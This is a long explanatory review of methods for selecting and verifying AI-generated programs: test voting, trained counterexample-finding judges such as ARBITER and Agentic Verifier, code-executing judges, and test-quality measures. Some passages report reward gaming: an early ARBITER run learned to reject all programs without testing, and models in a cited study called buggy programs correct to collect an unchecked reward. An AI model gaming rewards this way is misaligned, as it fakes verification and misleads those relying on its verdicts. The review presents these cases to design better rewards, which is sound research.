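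More calculation on the same table of test results probably won't help much. A Bayesian rule can allow for wrong tests, but Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, found that computing one such rule more exactly changed none of its choices at the default settings.

Many tests are also uninformative. A test that every candidate passes adds one point to every count, so it doesn't change the ranking by count. Under CodeT, however, such a test can change the winner because it makes group size matter more. In the median example, the pair wins under the square-root version, but with two more tests that all five candidates pass, the trio leads by about 8.66 to 8.49.

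*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared random inputs with those in the benchmarks' own test suites on contest problems. Candidates voted on each input, and every candidate that gave the most common output earned a point. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the benchmark's inputs worked better than 64 random ones, so the team trained a judge to search for inputs that separate candidates.

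Finally, a larger pool of candidates contains more wrong programs that pass by luck. Suppose each wrong program has a 40% chance of passing each of ten correct tests, independently. Its chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one wrong program passes all ten is about 1% among 100 wrong programs and about 65% among 10,000.

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) analyses how accurately these methods pick correct programs, assuming that programs and tests are right or wrong independently. Counting passed tests approaches perfect accuracy as the number of correct tests grows, but its accuracy falls towards zero as wrong candidates are added. CodeT improves with more candidates if a large enough share of them are correct. Otherwise it gets worse, because the largest group of wrong programs grows too fast for the correct group to make up the difference with the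 tests it passes.

Newer results fit this pattern loosely. The 2026 contest study used two Qwen3 models from 2025 to write programs, with 512 tests or inputs per problem. Averaging its results over five benchmarks for the larger model gives these percentages of correct choices:

| Rule | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Counting (CodeRM) | 54.2 | 53.9 |
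| CodeT | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| MBR-Exec, soft | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Voting on outputs for random inputs | 56.0 | 56.1 |

Counting did worse with the larger pool in six of the ten pairings of model and benchmark, CodeT in three and soft MBR-Exec in none. Many of these changes are only one or two problems, so the differences between the three rules are less certain than each rule's gain of about four points over a random choice. Voting on outputs did best here, probably because working out the expected output of a contest problem can be as hard as solving it.

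Output agreement is riskier as a training reward than as a way to pick one program. In selection, a wrong majority normally spoils the answer to only one problem. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) warns that if a model learns from that majority, repeated updates can strengthen the mistake and carry it over to other problems.

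## Judges trained to search for a failing input

Voting on outputs helps only if some inputs make the candidates behave differently, and random inputs rarely do. A contest problem may allow lists of 300,000 numbers, while a faulty program may fail on only a few unusual lists. If one legal input in a thousand separates two programs, 64 random inputs have about a 6% chance of including one, and even 512 have only about a 40% chance.

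Ma and colleagues found that random inputs did worse than a benchmark's own inputs. They then trained a language model, Agentic Verifier, to search for discriminating inputs, which are legal inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs.

### Agentic Verifier: separating two candidates

The model receives a contest problem and two candidate programs. Over several turns it can run Python or C++ code, for example to compare both candidates' results on an input. It finishes by writing a generator, a short program that prints one test input. A line or two of Python can print 200,000 numbers, so the model can produce inputs far too long to write out.

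The model doesn't need the expected output. If a problem has only one right answer and the candidates disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, so the final choice still depends on a vote among all the candidates.

The input has to be legal, because two correct programs may behave differently on an input that breaks the problem's rules, such as an empty list when the list must contain at least one number. For each training problem, a language model wrote a validator, a program that reads an input and prints YES if it is legal and NO if it isn't. The team kept only validators that agreed with all of its trusted tests. This catches validators that are too strict, but not ones that accept illegal inputs.

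The reward for an input *x* depends on whether it is legal and whether it separates candidates *a* and *b*:

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x \text{ is illegal or missing} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ give the same output} \\ 1 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ give different outputs} \end{cases}$$

An illegal input scores worse than a legal one that doesn't distinguish between programs, which encourages the model to check the rules before submitting an unusual input.

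To make training tasks, the team paired programs that gave different outputs on at least one known test, so there was always an input that separated them. A large model, Qwen3-235B, attempted the tasks. The team kept about 60,000 successful attempts and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They then trained this model with reinforcement learning on 10,000 tasks chosen for their difficulty, including pairs that very few inputs could separate.

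At selection time, the trained model generates 512 inputs for each problem from randomly chosen pairs of candidates, and the candidates vote on the outputs. With Qwen3-235B's candidates, the chosen candidate was correct 58.1% of the time with 8 candidates and 59.5% with 64, averaged over the five benchmarks, compared with about 56% for random inputs. The difference was largest on the hard problems in OJBench, a set of contest problems, where a randomly chosen candidate was correct 9.9% of the time, compared with 24.7% for voting on random inputs and 44.0% for voting on Agentic Verifier's inputs.

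In a smaller test with 64 inputs per problem, training mattered more than size. Untrained models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters both reached about 43% on OJBench, while the trained 30-billion-parameter model reached 47.3%. But all these comparisons match the number of inputs, not the amount of computation. A random generator can produce many inputs with little computation, whereas Agentic Verifier runs a new session of reasoning and code execution for each one.

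Some of its inputs also produced different answers from programs that a benchmark had marked as correct. In one problem, a program repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list, scoring the difference between them, to maximise the total. For the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], one of these programs returned 159 and another returned 167. The number left at the end must be the first, third, fifth or seventh, which limits the total to 157, 99, 122 or 159 respectively. An answer of 167 is therefore impossible, although the program that returned it had passed every test in the benchmark.

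### What a counterexample proves

A program is correct only if it gives a right answer for every legal input, so a single failing input proves it wrong. If a judge finds no failing input, a longer search makes its acceptance of the program more credible, but only a search that covers every legal input can prove the program correct.

Deng and colleagues describe a program that earned full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The task was to construct a list of numbers with given minimums and maximums. The program used zero to mean "no minimum given", although zero was also a legal minimum. When asked for a list of one number with a minimum of 0, it printed −1, even though [0] is a valid answer. Anyone can check this failure in a few seconds, but the official tests had not shown that the program was correct.

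For harder problems, checking a counterexample takes more steps. The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese programming site, lets its users "hack" one another's programs by submitting inputs that might break them. The site first runs a validator on the input, then runs a reference solution to get the expected output, and finally runs the target program. If the target fails, the site adds the input to its tests.

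In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the site's records to build UOJ-Bench. Its hacking tasks consist of 479 easier programs that fail the standard tests and 1,046 harder ones that passed them until another user found a counterexample. The best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, broke 61.4% of the easier programs and 44.2% of the harder ones on its first attempt. With up to 100 attempts, it broke 93 of 100 sampled harder programs.

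Models can also find faults that nobody has found before. Given many attempts, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of 5,060 programs that had full marks on UOJ, though the researchers had favored problems with many past hacks. The model did about as well with ten independent attempts as it did over ten turns in which it saw the target's output after each failure. Xu and colleagues estimate that checking a year's submissions with repeated attempts would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for running the ordinary tests.

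### ARBITER: judging one candidate

ARBITER, the judge by Deng and colleagues, searches for a failing input and judges whether a single candidate program is correct. It can make up to 30 tool calls before it must submit its verdict, its diagnosis and any counterexample generator. An online judge outside the sandbox checks the generated input with a validator and a reference solution. ARBITER's training reward depends on the result, but ARBITER never sees it during the task.

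ARBITER found a failing input for another program that had received full marks from USACO. It first compared the program's answers with those of a simple brute-force solution on 2,000 random cases and found no difference. It then examined the running time and found a loop whose length was the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. With a four-line generator, it produced an input in which all 200,000 cows were identical, which made the program take 40 billion steps and exceed the time limit.

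The researchers trained ARBITER from the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 20,000 programs, 85% of which were wrong. Many of the wrong programs passed most of the official tests, so their faults were probably subtle.

In an early experiment, the reward depended only on whether the model's verdict was right. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%, and the average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one. The model could be right on 85% of the training programs by rejecting all of them. A correct rejection earned the same reward whether the model had tested the program carefully or guessed, so it had little reason to keep testing.

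The final reward pays mostly for evidence. For a wrong program, ARBITER can earn up to 1 point:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict is a rejection | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The verdict names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Rejecting every program without testing now earns only about 0.04 points on average, leaving aside the few programs that don't compile. Correctly accepting a program still earns a full point, because a correct program has no counterexample. Accepting everything would therefore earn 0.15 on average, more than blind rejection but far less than a model can earn by finding real failures. If ARBITER finds a failing input for a program that passed the official tests, it gets a bonus of 0.10.

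The small rewards for a working generator and a legal input give the model something to learn from before it can find real failures. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* splits training into two stages for the same reason. A model with 1.5 billion parameters received almost no reward for long periods when only full counterexamples counted. The first stage therefore rewarded any test that agreed with a reference solution, and the second also required the test to break a wrong program. Agentic Verifier instead started by imitating a larger model's successes.

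How much to pay for a counterexample is a delicate choice. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to call a program correct or to call it buggy and supply a counterexample. "Correct" always earned a reward of *b*, even for a buggy program, to imitate bugs that the available tests miss. A counterexample earned *r*, but only if it worked. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, searching pays better on a buggy program when

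$$\frac{p \, r}{b} > 1$$

One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so the reward for a working counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". No run above the threshold ended with the model labeling nearly all buggy programs correct. But too large a reward caused the opposite error. When *pr*/*b* was 3, the two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. ARBITER's training is less prone to producing a model that accepts buggy programs, because a false acceptance earns no reward if the official tests catch the bug.

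Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point for each false acceptance. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of ARBITER's acceptances that were right from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs that it accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version, though whether that was the right choice depends on how the verdicts are used.

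### USACO-JUDGE and what tools added

Every program in UOJ-Bench's hacking tasks is wrong, so a judge could get perfect verdict accuracy by rejecting all of them. Deng and colleagues therefore built USACO-JUDGE, which contains 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USACO contests. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs, a third of which are correct. The wrong ones range from programs that fail most tests to nearly correct ones. Because USACO doesn't publish validators, experienced competitive programmers wrote one for each problem.

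Training raised the model's verdict accuracy on USACO-JUDGE from 71.41% to 87.41%, with the same tools before and after. Across USACO-JUDGE and UOJ-Bench combined, the share of wrong programs for which the model found a working counterexample rose from 40.61% to 62.67%. More than 70% of those wrong programs come from UOJ-Bench.

The results on USACO-JUDGE alone show how much came from tools and how much from training:

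| Version of the 35B model | Verdicts, easy | Verdicts, hard | Counterexamples, easy | Counterexamples, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 66.4% | 64.6% | 32.0% | 21.7% |
| With tools | 85.6% | 65.3% | 79.4% | 45.9% |
| With tools and training (ARBITER) | 94.2% | 84.5% | 96.6% | 79.4% |

On hard problems, giving an untrained judge tools more than doubled the number of counterexamples it found but hardly changed the accuracy of its verdicts. With or without tools, the untrained judge was slightly less accurate than one that rejected every program, which would be right about 67% of the time.

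With tools, the untrained model's accuracy barely changed, but its verdicts on both correct and wrong programs changed substantially. It accepted 61% of the correct programs, up from 25%. But it rejected fewer of the wrong programs, submitting a counterexample generator for only 70% of them, down from 87%. This is probably because the model ran some tests, saw no failure and took that as evidence of correctness. After training, ARBITER submitted a generator for 92% of the wrong programs and accepted 67% of the correct ones.

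Some larger models found more counterexamples than ARBITER without running any code. GPT-5.5 found one for 81.5% of the pooled programs, Claude Opus 4.8 for 75.7% and GLM-5.2 for 66.3%. ARBITER's advantage is its price. Deng and colleagues estimate that its output costs less than half a cent per program, compared with about 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8. They report no results for these larger models with tools, so it is unclear from the table how much running code would have helped them.

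Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the written diagnoses and judged 83% correct. The most common error was claiming a bug in a program that had full marks, without a working counterexample.

### Choosing and repairing programs

For best-of-N selection, ARBITER reviews each candidate separately, and the system picks at random among those with the most acceptances. The table shows the percentage of correct choices from 64 candidates by the Qwen3-30B model:

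| Method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2 | 28.9 |
| Agentic Verifier | 73.7 | 34.9 |
| ARBITER, one review per candidate | 82.6 | 43.6 |
| ARBITER, eight reviews per candidate | 84.6 | 46.3 |
| Perfect selection | 86.3 | 50.0 |

These figures don't come from a single controlled experiment. The Agentic Verifier results are the published ones, whereas Deng and colleagues generated new candidates for ARBITER. The new pools had about the same share of correct programs but contained different programs, and the methods used different amounts of computation. ARBITER also started from a newer model than Agentic Verifier did, so some of its lead may come from better general programming ability. The gap is still large, and reviewing each program separately has an advantage over voting because a correct program can win even when most of the others share a mistake.

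ARBITER can also guide repairs. In one experiment, two models revised programs for USACO problems using either ARBITER's feedback or the online judge's verdict and score. With eight revisions allowed, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.1 points out of 100 on the hardest problems using ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis, compared with 35.5 using the online judge's feedback. The diagnosis was generally more useful for repair than the counterexample generator, and adding the generator to the diagnosis brought no consistent benefit.

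Counterexamples can still help with other kinds of repair. In *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair 118 programs that had failed formal verification. It repaired 39.0% of them with counterexamples from a trained model and 31.4% with counterexamples from the initial model.

On the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which allowed 50 submissions per problem, GPT-OSS-120B's expected score was 240.49 out of 600 before any revision. Revising with ARBITER's feedback raised it to 385.46, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12, compared with 334.6 when revising with feedback from the online judge.

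Both versions stayed within the submission limit, but they used different amounts of computation. Each request for feedback from the online judge used up a submission, so that version started with only ten programs per problem. ARBITER's reviews didn't count as submissions, so the other version could start with 50 programs for each problem or part of a problem. The experiment therefore shows what a private judge can add when official submissions are limited but computation is plentiful.

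### Other ways to generate failing tests

A counterexample generator doesn't need special training. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) builds one from existing models. Before searching for an input that makes a program fail, it tests its own validator with illegal inputs, which the validator should reject, and unusual legal ones, which it should accept. It repairs the validator if necessary, then does the same for the program that checks outputs. People had to help with fewer than 5% of these tools. A trusted solution supplies the expected output, so the model only has to find the input.

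With DeepSeek V3.2, CodeHacker found failing inputs for 64.8% of wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's tests. Without the model's extended reasoning, this fell to 23.8%. Adding CodeHacker's inputs to the benchmark raised the share of wrong programs it caught from about 85% to 96%.

Other test writers learn to test code thoroughly without aiming at a particular bug. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write tests that pass on correct code and reach as many of its branches as possible. Its small size makes it fast, but running a line of code doesn't necessarily expose a fault in it. The faulty median function has no branches, so the list [7] covers it as completely as [1, 3, 2, 5], the input that reveals the bug.

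## Reading, tracing and running code compared

A judge can sometimes find out what a program does without running it. Given the faulty median function and the list [1, 3, 2, 5], a judge that reads the code may notice that it has no special case for lists of even length. A judge that traces the code works through it line by line and predicts that it returns 3. A judge that executes the code runs it in the Python interpreter and also gets 3.

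Running the code is the most reliable way to learn what the program does on a given input. But it takes more time, needs a working sandbox, and shows only what happens on the inputs the judge tried. When researchers gave existing judges a tool for running code, their accuracy rose by as much as 40 percentage points on one benchmark and fell by about 10 on another.

### Large gains on hard problems, losses on easy ones

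In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added a code tool to several existing judges. They used 310 competition-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. For each problem, they paired the dataset's solution with a GPT-4 program that failed the tests. Each judge had to pick the better of the two.

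In the version with the tool, a language model first decides whether running code would help. OpenAI's code interpreter then checks each program separately and can write and run extra tests. A language model then reads the interpreter's conclusions and chooses between the programs. This setup raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge with a detailed prompt from 38% to 72%, and that of a simpler GPT-3.5 judge from 31% to 71%.

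When they only read the code, the judges in the study picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The wrong program in every pair came from GPT-4, and the judges were GPT models too. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured text similar to their own. If so, part of the gain came from overcoming a bias that would matter less if one model had written both programs. The score of 72% is 34 points higher than with reading alone, but 22 points higher than a coin toss.

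Adding the tool lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on easy problems, which were pairs of short programs based on HumanEval. The GPT-4-class judges were right more than 97% of the time on these pairs by reading the code alone. The researchers think noise from the code interpreter may be partly responsible for the drop.

The same tool can easily have both effects. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when it only reads, *f* the share of its wrong verdicts that running the code corrects, and *b* the share of its right verdicts that running the code spoils. The change in accuracy is

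$$\Delta = (1 - a)f - ab$$

Suppose that running the code corrects a fraction *f* = 60% of a judge's wrong verdicts and spoils a fraction *b* = 10% of its right ones. A judge with 38% accuracy would rise to about 71%, while a judge with 97% accuracy would fall to about 89%. Accuracy stays the same when the judge's initial accuracy is *a* = *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is about 86% here. The real rates probably differ between easy and hard problems, but a judge that is nearly always right has few wrong verdicts to correct and many right ones that could be spoiled.

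When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the surrounding steps, its accuracy didn't improve noticeably on any of the four datasets they tried, including APPS. With the more detailed prompt, many of its answers no longer followed the required format.

### A model has to learn to use the tool

*CodeJudgeBench* contains 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. Both answers come from the same model, which avoids the mismatch between authors in the APPS pairs. The answers are new programs, repairs of faulty programs, or test cases.

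Xu and colleagues used this benchmark, among others, to evaluate their code-running judge, TIR-Judge. The table shows how often each model picked the right answer:

| Model | Reading only | With the tool, untrained | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5% | 66.3% | not trained |

Without training, the tool made both Qwen models worse. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, used the tool for pairwise judging, its accuracy stayed level or fell on all four sets of code tasks in the study. The biggest drop, from 80.0% to 69.5%, was on the code part of the RM-Bench benchmark. Xu and colleagues explain that Gemini sometimes called the tool too many times and failed to finish properly.

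The Qwen models were trained by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples covering code, mathematics, safety and ordinary chat. A correct verdict earned the full reward of 1 only if the judge's code ran without errors, the judge ran code at most three times, and the answer followed the required format. Otherwise a correct verdict earned 0.1. For chat and safety questions, the judge earned the full reward only if it didn't run any code, which taught it when running code was unnecessary.

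Training reduced syntax errors in the 8B model's code from 4.95% to 1.20%. That drop is too small to explain a 14-point rise in accuracy, so the model probably also learned to run more useful checks or to interpret the results better.

The rise from 60.8% to 69.3% combines the effects of the tool and the training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution turned off. The judge with the tool did better on reasoning and on checking whether an answer followed instructions, so the tool contributed something beyond the training. The text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

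Other ways of improving a reading judge can work as well or better. RRM-32B, a text-only judge trained on 420,000 examples, scored 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench. It has four times as many parameters as the 8B model, but size alone doesn't explain its lead, because another text-only judge of the same size scored 65.8%.

Letting the model reason for longer also helps. Xu and colleagues had turned off Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning. In *CodeJudgeBench*, the same model scored 71.2% on the code-writing pairs and averaged 65.6% across the three kinds of task with extended reasoning on and without running any code. The prompts and scoring differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with TIR-Judge's 69.3%, but they suggest that 60.8% is a weak baseline for this model.

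TIR-Judge has a clearer advantage over RRM, a text-only judge of similar size, when it selects among candidates. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 practical programming tasks, DeepSeek-Coder solved 285 with a single attempt at each. The total rose to 379 when the 7B version of RRM selected among the model's candidates, and to 448 when the 8B TIR-Judge did. With candidates from two other models, TIR-Judge's lead over RRM was smaller, at 26 and 39 tasks.

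### Predicting what a program will do

An early compromise between reading and testing was to run the program without writing tests. *LEVER* (Ni et al., 2023) trained a model to estimate whether a program was correct from the task description, the code and the result of running it. If a user asks how many customers live in Paris and the database query returns a list of names, the result is clearly wrong, even though nobody has supplied the right number. LEVER combined the trained model's estimate with the probability the code-writing model gave the program, then added up the scores of all programs with the same result. With code-davinci-002, this raised accuracy by 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points on four benchmarks.

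A model can also learn to predict the result of running code. Meta trained its Code World Model (2025) partly on execution traces, which are records of the lines a program executes and the values its variables take. A judge with this skill could write a test, predict what the candidate would return, and compare that with the expected output, without needing a sandbox.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, studied how to train such predictions. They generated Python programs of increasing complexity, ran them, and turned the traces into questions with known answers, such as which line runs next or what value a variable has. In reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters earned 1 point for predicting the right final output, plus the share of the questions about intermediate steps that it answered correctly. Its accuracy on three kinds of prediction was:

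| Version of the 7B model | Final output | Execution path | Variable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Rewarded for inputs and outputs only | 83.5% | 51.4% | 67.2% |
| Rewarded for outputs and steps | 85.6% | 73.0% | 74.5% |

The middle row shows that a model can learn to predict a program's outputs well while still tracing its execution poorly. It may be relying on what such programs usually return, which would fail on a program with an unusual bug. Rewarding the intermediate steps largely closed this gap.

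Tang and colleagues didn't test their model as a judge. If a judge predicted outputs with the same 85.6% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would predict all the outputs in a set of five tests correctly only 46% of the time. If it rejected a program after any mismatch, it would therefore reject more than half of all correct programs, even if every expected output was right.

Passing buggy code may be a harder mistake to notice than failing correct code. A model that reads a buggy function named "median" might predict that it returns 2.5 for [1, 3, 2, 5], because a correct one would. The prediction would match the expected output, so the model would pass the code.

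The accuracy of predicted execution also depends on the programming language. *Themis* (2026), which argues for judges that score code without running it, acknowledges that models used in place of an interpreter do noticeably worse on languages with little training data. Judges that only read code also need the most help with these languages.

The same idea can apply to judging tests. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the text alone whether newly generated tests would run, cover more of the code, and catch more deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69. That may be good enough to discard some weak tests without running them, but the rest still need to be run.

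### Scoring code without running it

A judge does not need to predict a program's output if it can learn to recognise correct code directly. *CodeScaler* describes a reward model built for this purpose. Its developers started with a general 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained it on about 52,600 pairs of programs, which another model had written for problems with carefully checked tests. In each pair, one program had passed every test and the other had failed at least one. They also added correct-looking programs written for different problems as wrong answers, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code fits the task.

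Given one correct and one incorrect program, CodeScaler scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Its developers tested it on programs written by the same model, and for the same set of problems, as its training data, so accuracy on unfamiliar problems may be lower.

CodeScaler's main advantage over running tests is speed. On 467 contest problems with eight candidates each, it scored the candidates in an average of 0.31 seconds per problem. CURE, which writes eight tests per problem and runs every candidate on them, took 3.20 seconds. It spent about two thirds of that time writing the tests, but even with the tests already written, running them would have taken about 1.1 seconds per problem. CodeScaler's selections were about as accurate as CURE's across four benchmarks.

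CodeScaler also worked well as a training reward. Its developers trained two models on 24,000 problems, using different sources of reward. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
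| Running supplied tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The developers attribute CodeScaler's lead over running tests to its more detailed scores. CodeScaler ranks attempts even when all of them fail, so the model can learn from the one that looks closest to correct. CodeScaler also beat running model-written tests from the KodCode dataset, by 35.3 to 33.5 for the 8B model.

The two older reward models did worse than running tests, which shows that training on a score with no link to the program's behaviour can be risky. In a longer run with 44,000 problems, training with Skywork collapsed as the model's answers became extremely long and its rewards dropped. CodeScaler reduced this risk by checking every program's syntax and giving zero reward to any that failed.

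CodeScaler doesn't remove the need to run code. Its training labels came from running programs on tests, and the quality of those labels mattered. The developers trained a second version on attempts at KodCode's problems, then used each version to train a code-writing model. The model trained with the second version did worse on all three benchmarks they compared, scoring 11.6% instead of 16.0% on Codeforces contest problems. CodeScaler also gives no counterexample, so a programmer who receives a low score has no failing case to rerun.

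*Themis* adds that finding code that is ready to run is a bottleneck in training, and that running it on tests doesn't measure qualities such as readability. A reading judge can score a fragment of a program whose database or other files are missing, whereas an executing judge would first have to build substitutes for them.

### Evidence that fits both right and wrong programs

Breaking a judgment into small claims might seem to offer some of the rigour of testing without running the code. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tried this with MARCH, a published framework designed to check text against retrieved documents. One agent assesses a program, a second turns that assessment into a list of claims, and a third checks each claim without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The framework picks the program for which more of the claims pass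 this check.

On CodeJudgeBench, MARCH picked the right program in only 20.7% of comparisons, while the same Qwen3 models were right 73.4% of the time when asked directly. MARCH rarely picked the wrong program, but it declared a tie in 78% to 95% of comparisons, and a tie doesn't count as a right answer. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

Aly and colleagues attributed the ties to the claims. In 76.6% of comparisons, the system generated the same questions for both programs, and the checker accepted about 81% of the claims. In the median example, "the function sorts the list first" is true of both the correct version and the faulty one, so checking that claim more carefully wouldn't help the judge choose between them. When the researchers made the system withhold a verdict if the questions were identical, accuracy on the remaining comparisons rose to 36.9%, still about half the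 direct judge's.

Running code can be equally uninformative. Both median functions return 7 for the list [7], so a judge that runs only that test gets no more information than MARCH did.

Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, found a realistic version of this problem in simulators written by language models. These simulators read records of a process, such as a bank handling loan applications, and answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. In the records for one loan process, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One simulator ignored the recorded times and always assumed one day. It reproduced the past perfectly, but when asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it gave an answer that was a day late.

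Simulators written by two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of the total. Of these, 207 came from simulators that had exactly reproduced the relevant past records. Running the simulators on past data therefore missed most of the errors, because that data never exercised the faulty parts.

Several judges decided whether to trust a simulator's answer. One Haiku judge read the code, the records and the answer. Another could also run the simulator in a sandbox for up to eight turns, but its instructions didn't explain how to test. It ran code for only 41.8% of the answers it judged. A Sonnet judge with the same access ran code for 11 of 50 answers.

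The Haiku judge that only read code was wrong about 0.6% of the answers it trusted, compared with 1.3% for the Haiku judge that could run code. The sandbox brought no visible benefit, but this doesn't show that running code did harm, because the second judge was given a smaller set of answers and trusted a larger share of them.

A third system, Vouch, always ran tests chosen for the type of question. For example, if a question changed how long one applicant took, Vouch changed the time for another applicant and checked that the simulator's output changed too. This check uses a metamorphic relation, so it doesn't require the right answer. Vouch averaged about 1.5 runs of the simulator per question. Among the answers the Haiku judge with the sandbox had assessed, Vouch accepted no wrong ones. At the same coverage, 1.4% of the answers the Haiku judge was most confident about were wrong. However,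 over the whole experiment, Vouch did not accept 7.1% of the correct answers.

### Where running the code is worth it

The potential gain from running code depends on how many verdicts a reading judge gets wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* gives these accuracies for judges that only read, on pairs of newly written programs:

| Reading judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% |
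| Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% |

The figures for hard pairs are low partly because the benchmark's difficulty levels are based on how many leading models judged each pair correctly. Even so, a 2025 judge that only read the code had almost no room to improve on the easy pairs. With the illustrative rates used earlier, running code would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 9 points on easy pairs and raise it by about 16 on hard ones.

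That estimate is probably too high for hard problems, because a judge that runs code still has to find an input that exposes the bug. Before ARBITER was trained, tools made it much more accurate on easy contest problems but barely helped on hard ones. Running code should therefore help most when a bug is hard to see but easy to trigger, as in a long program that fails on ordinary inputs.

Most of these comparisons used models from 2023 to 2025. The simulator study used newer ones, but its Sonnet 5.5 judges assessed too few answers to show whether running code helped. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could find counterexamples for most wrong contest programs without running anything. For short, self-contained programs, the gains in the older studies are therefore probably larger than those a current model would get from running code.

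For a strong judge, the most important figure is the share of its right verdicts that become wrong when it runs the code. A judge that is 97% accurate without running code would become less accurate if running it overturned more than about 3% of the right verdicts, even if it also corrected every mistake. Training can lower that share. A judge can also lower it without training by rechecking the expected output of any failing test before rejecting a program.

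## How often judge-written tests are wrong or too weak

Knowing how often judge-written tests are wrong helps a judge decide whether to blame the program when a test fails. A wrong test requires something the task doesn't, so correct code can fail it (a false rejection). A weak test requires nothing wrong but lets faulty code pass (a false acceptance), either because its input doesn't trigger the bug or because it checks too little of the result.

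### Validity, coverage and mutation testing

Researchers usually look for wrong tests by running them on a reference solution. If the reference solution fails a test, the test is invalid. A test that passes this check can still be wrong, because it may reject another correct solution that works differently.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches (the paths it can take at a condition) that run during testing. Low coverage means that the tests never reached some of the code, but tests can have high coverage without checking what the code produced.

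Mutation testing comes closer to measuring how well tests catch bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change meant to introduce a bug, such as `<` in place of `<=`. It then runs the tests on each copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so even a thorough set of tests may score below 100%.

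The median function shows how these measures can disagree. A correct version needs a branch for lists of even length:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

Each of these pairs of tests runs every line and both branches:

| Tests (input → expected output) | Correct function | Function that returns the upper middle number |
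|---|---|---|
| [7] → 7 and [1, 3, 2, 5] → 3 | fails | passes |
| [7] → 7 and [5, 2, 2, 1] → 2 | passes | passes |
| [7] → 7 and [1, 3, 2, 5] → 2.5 | passes | fails |

The pair of tests that expects 3 has 100% coverage even though 3 is wrong. A coverage tool records each line as it runs, and the line that calculates 2.5 runs before the assertion compares 2.5 with 3. The pair that uses [5, 2, 2, 1] is valid but weak. A mutation tool could reveal this by replacing the average of the two middle numbers with the upper one, since both tests would still pass.

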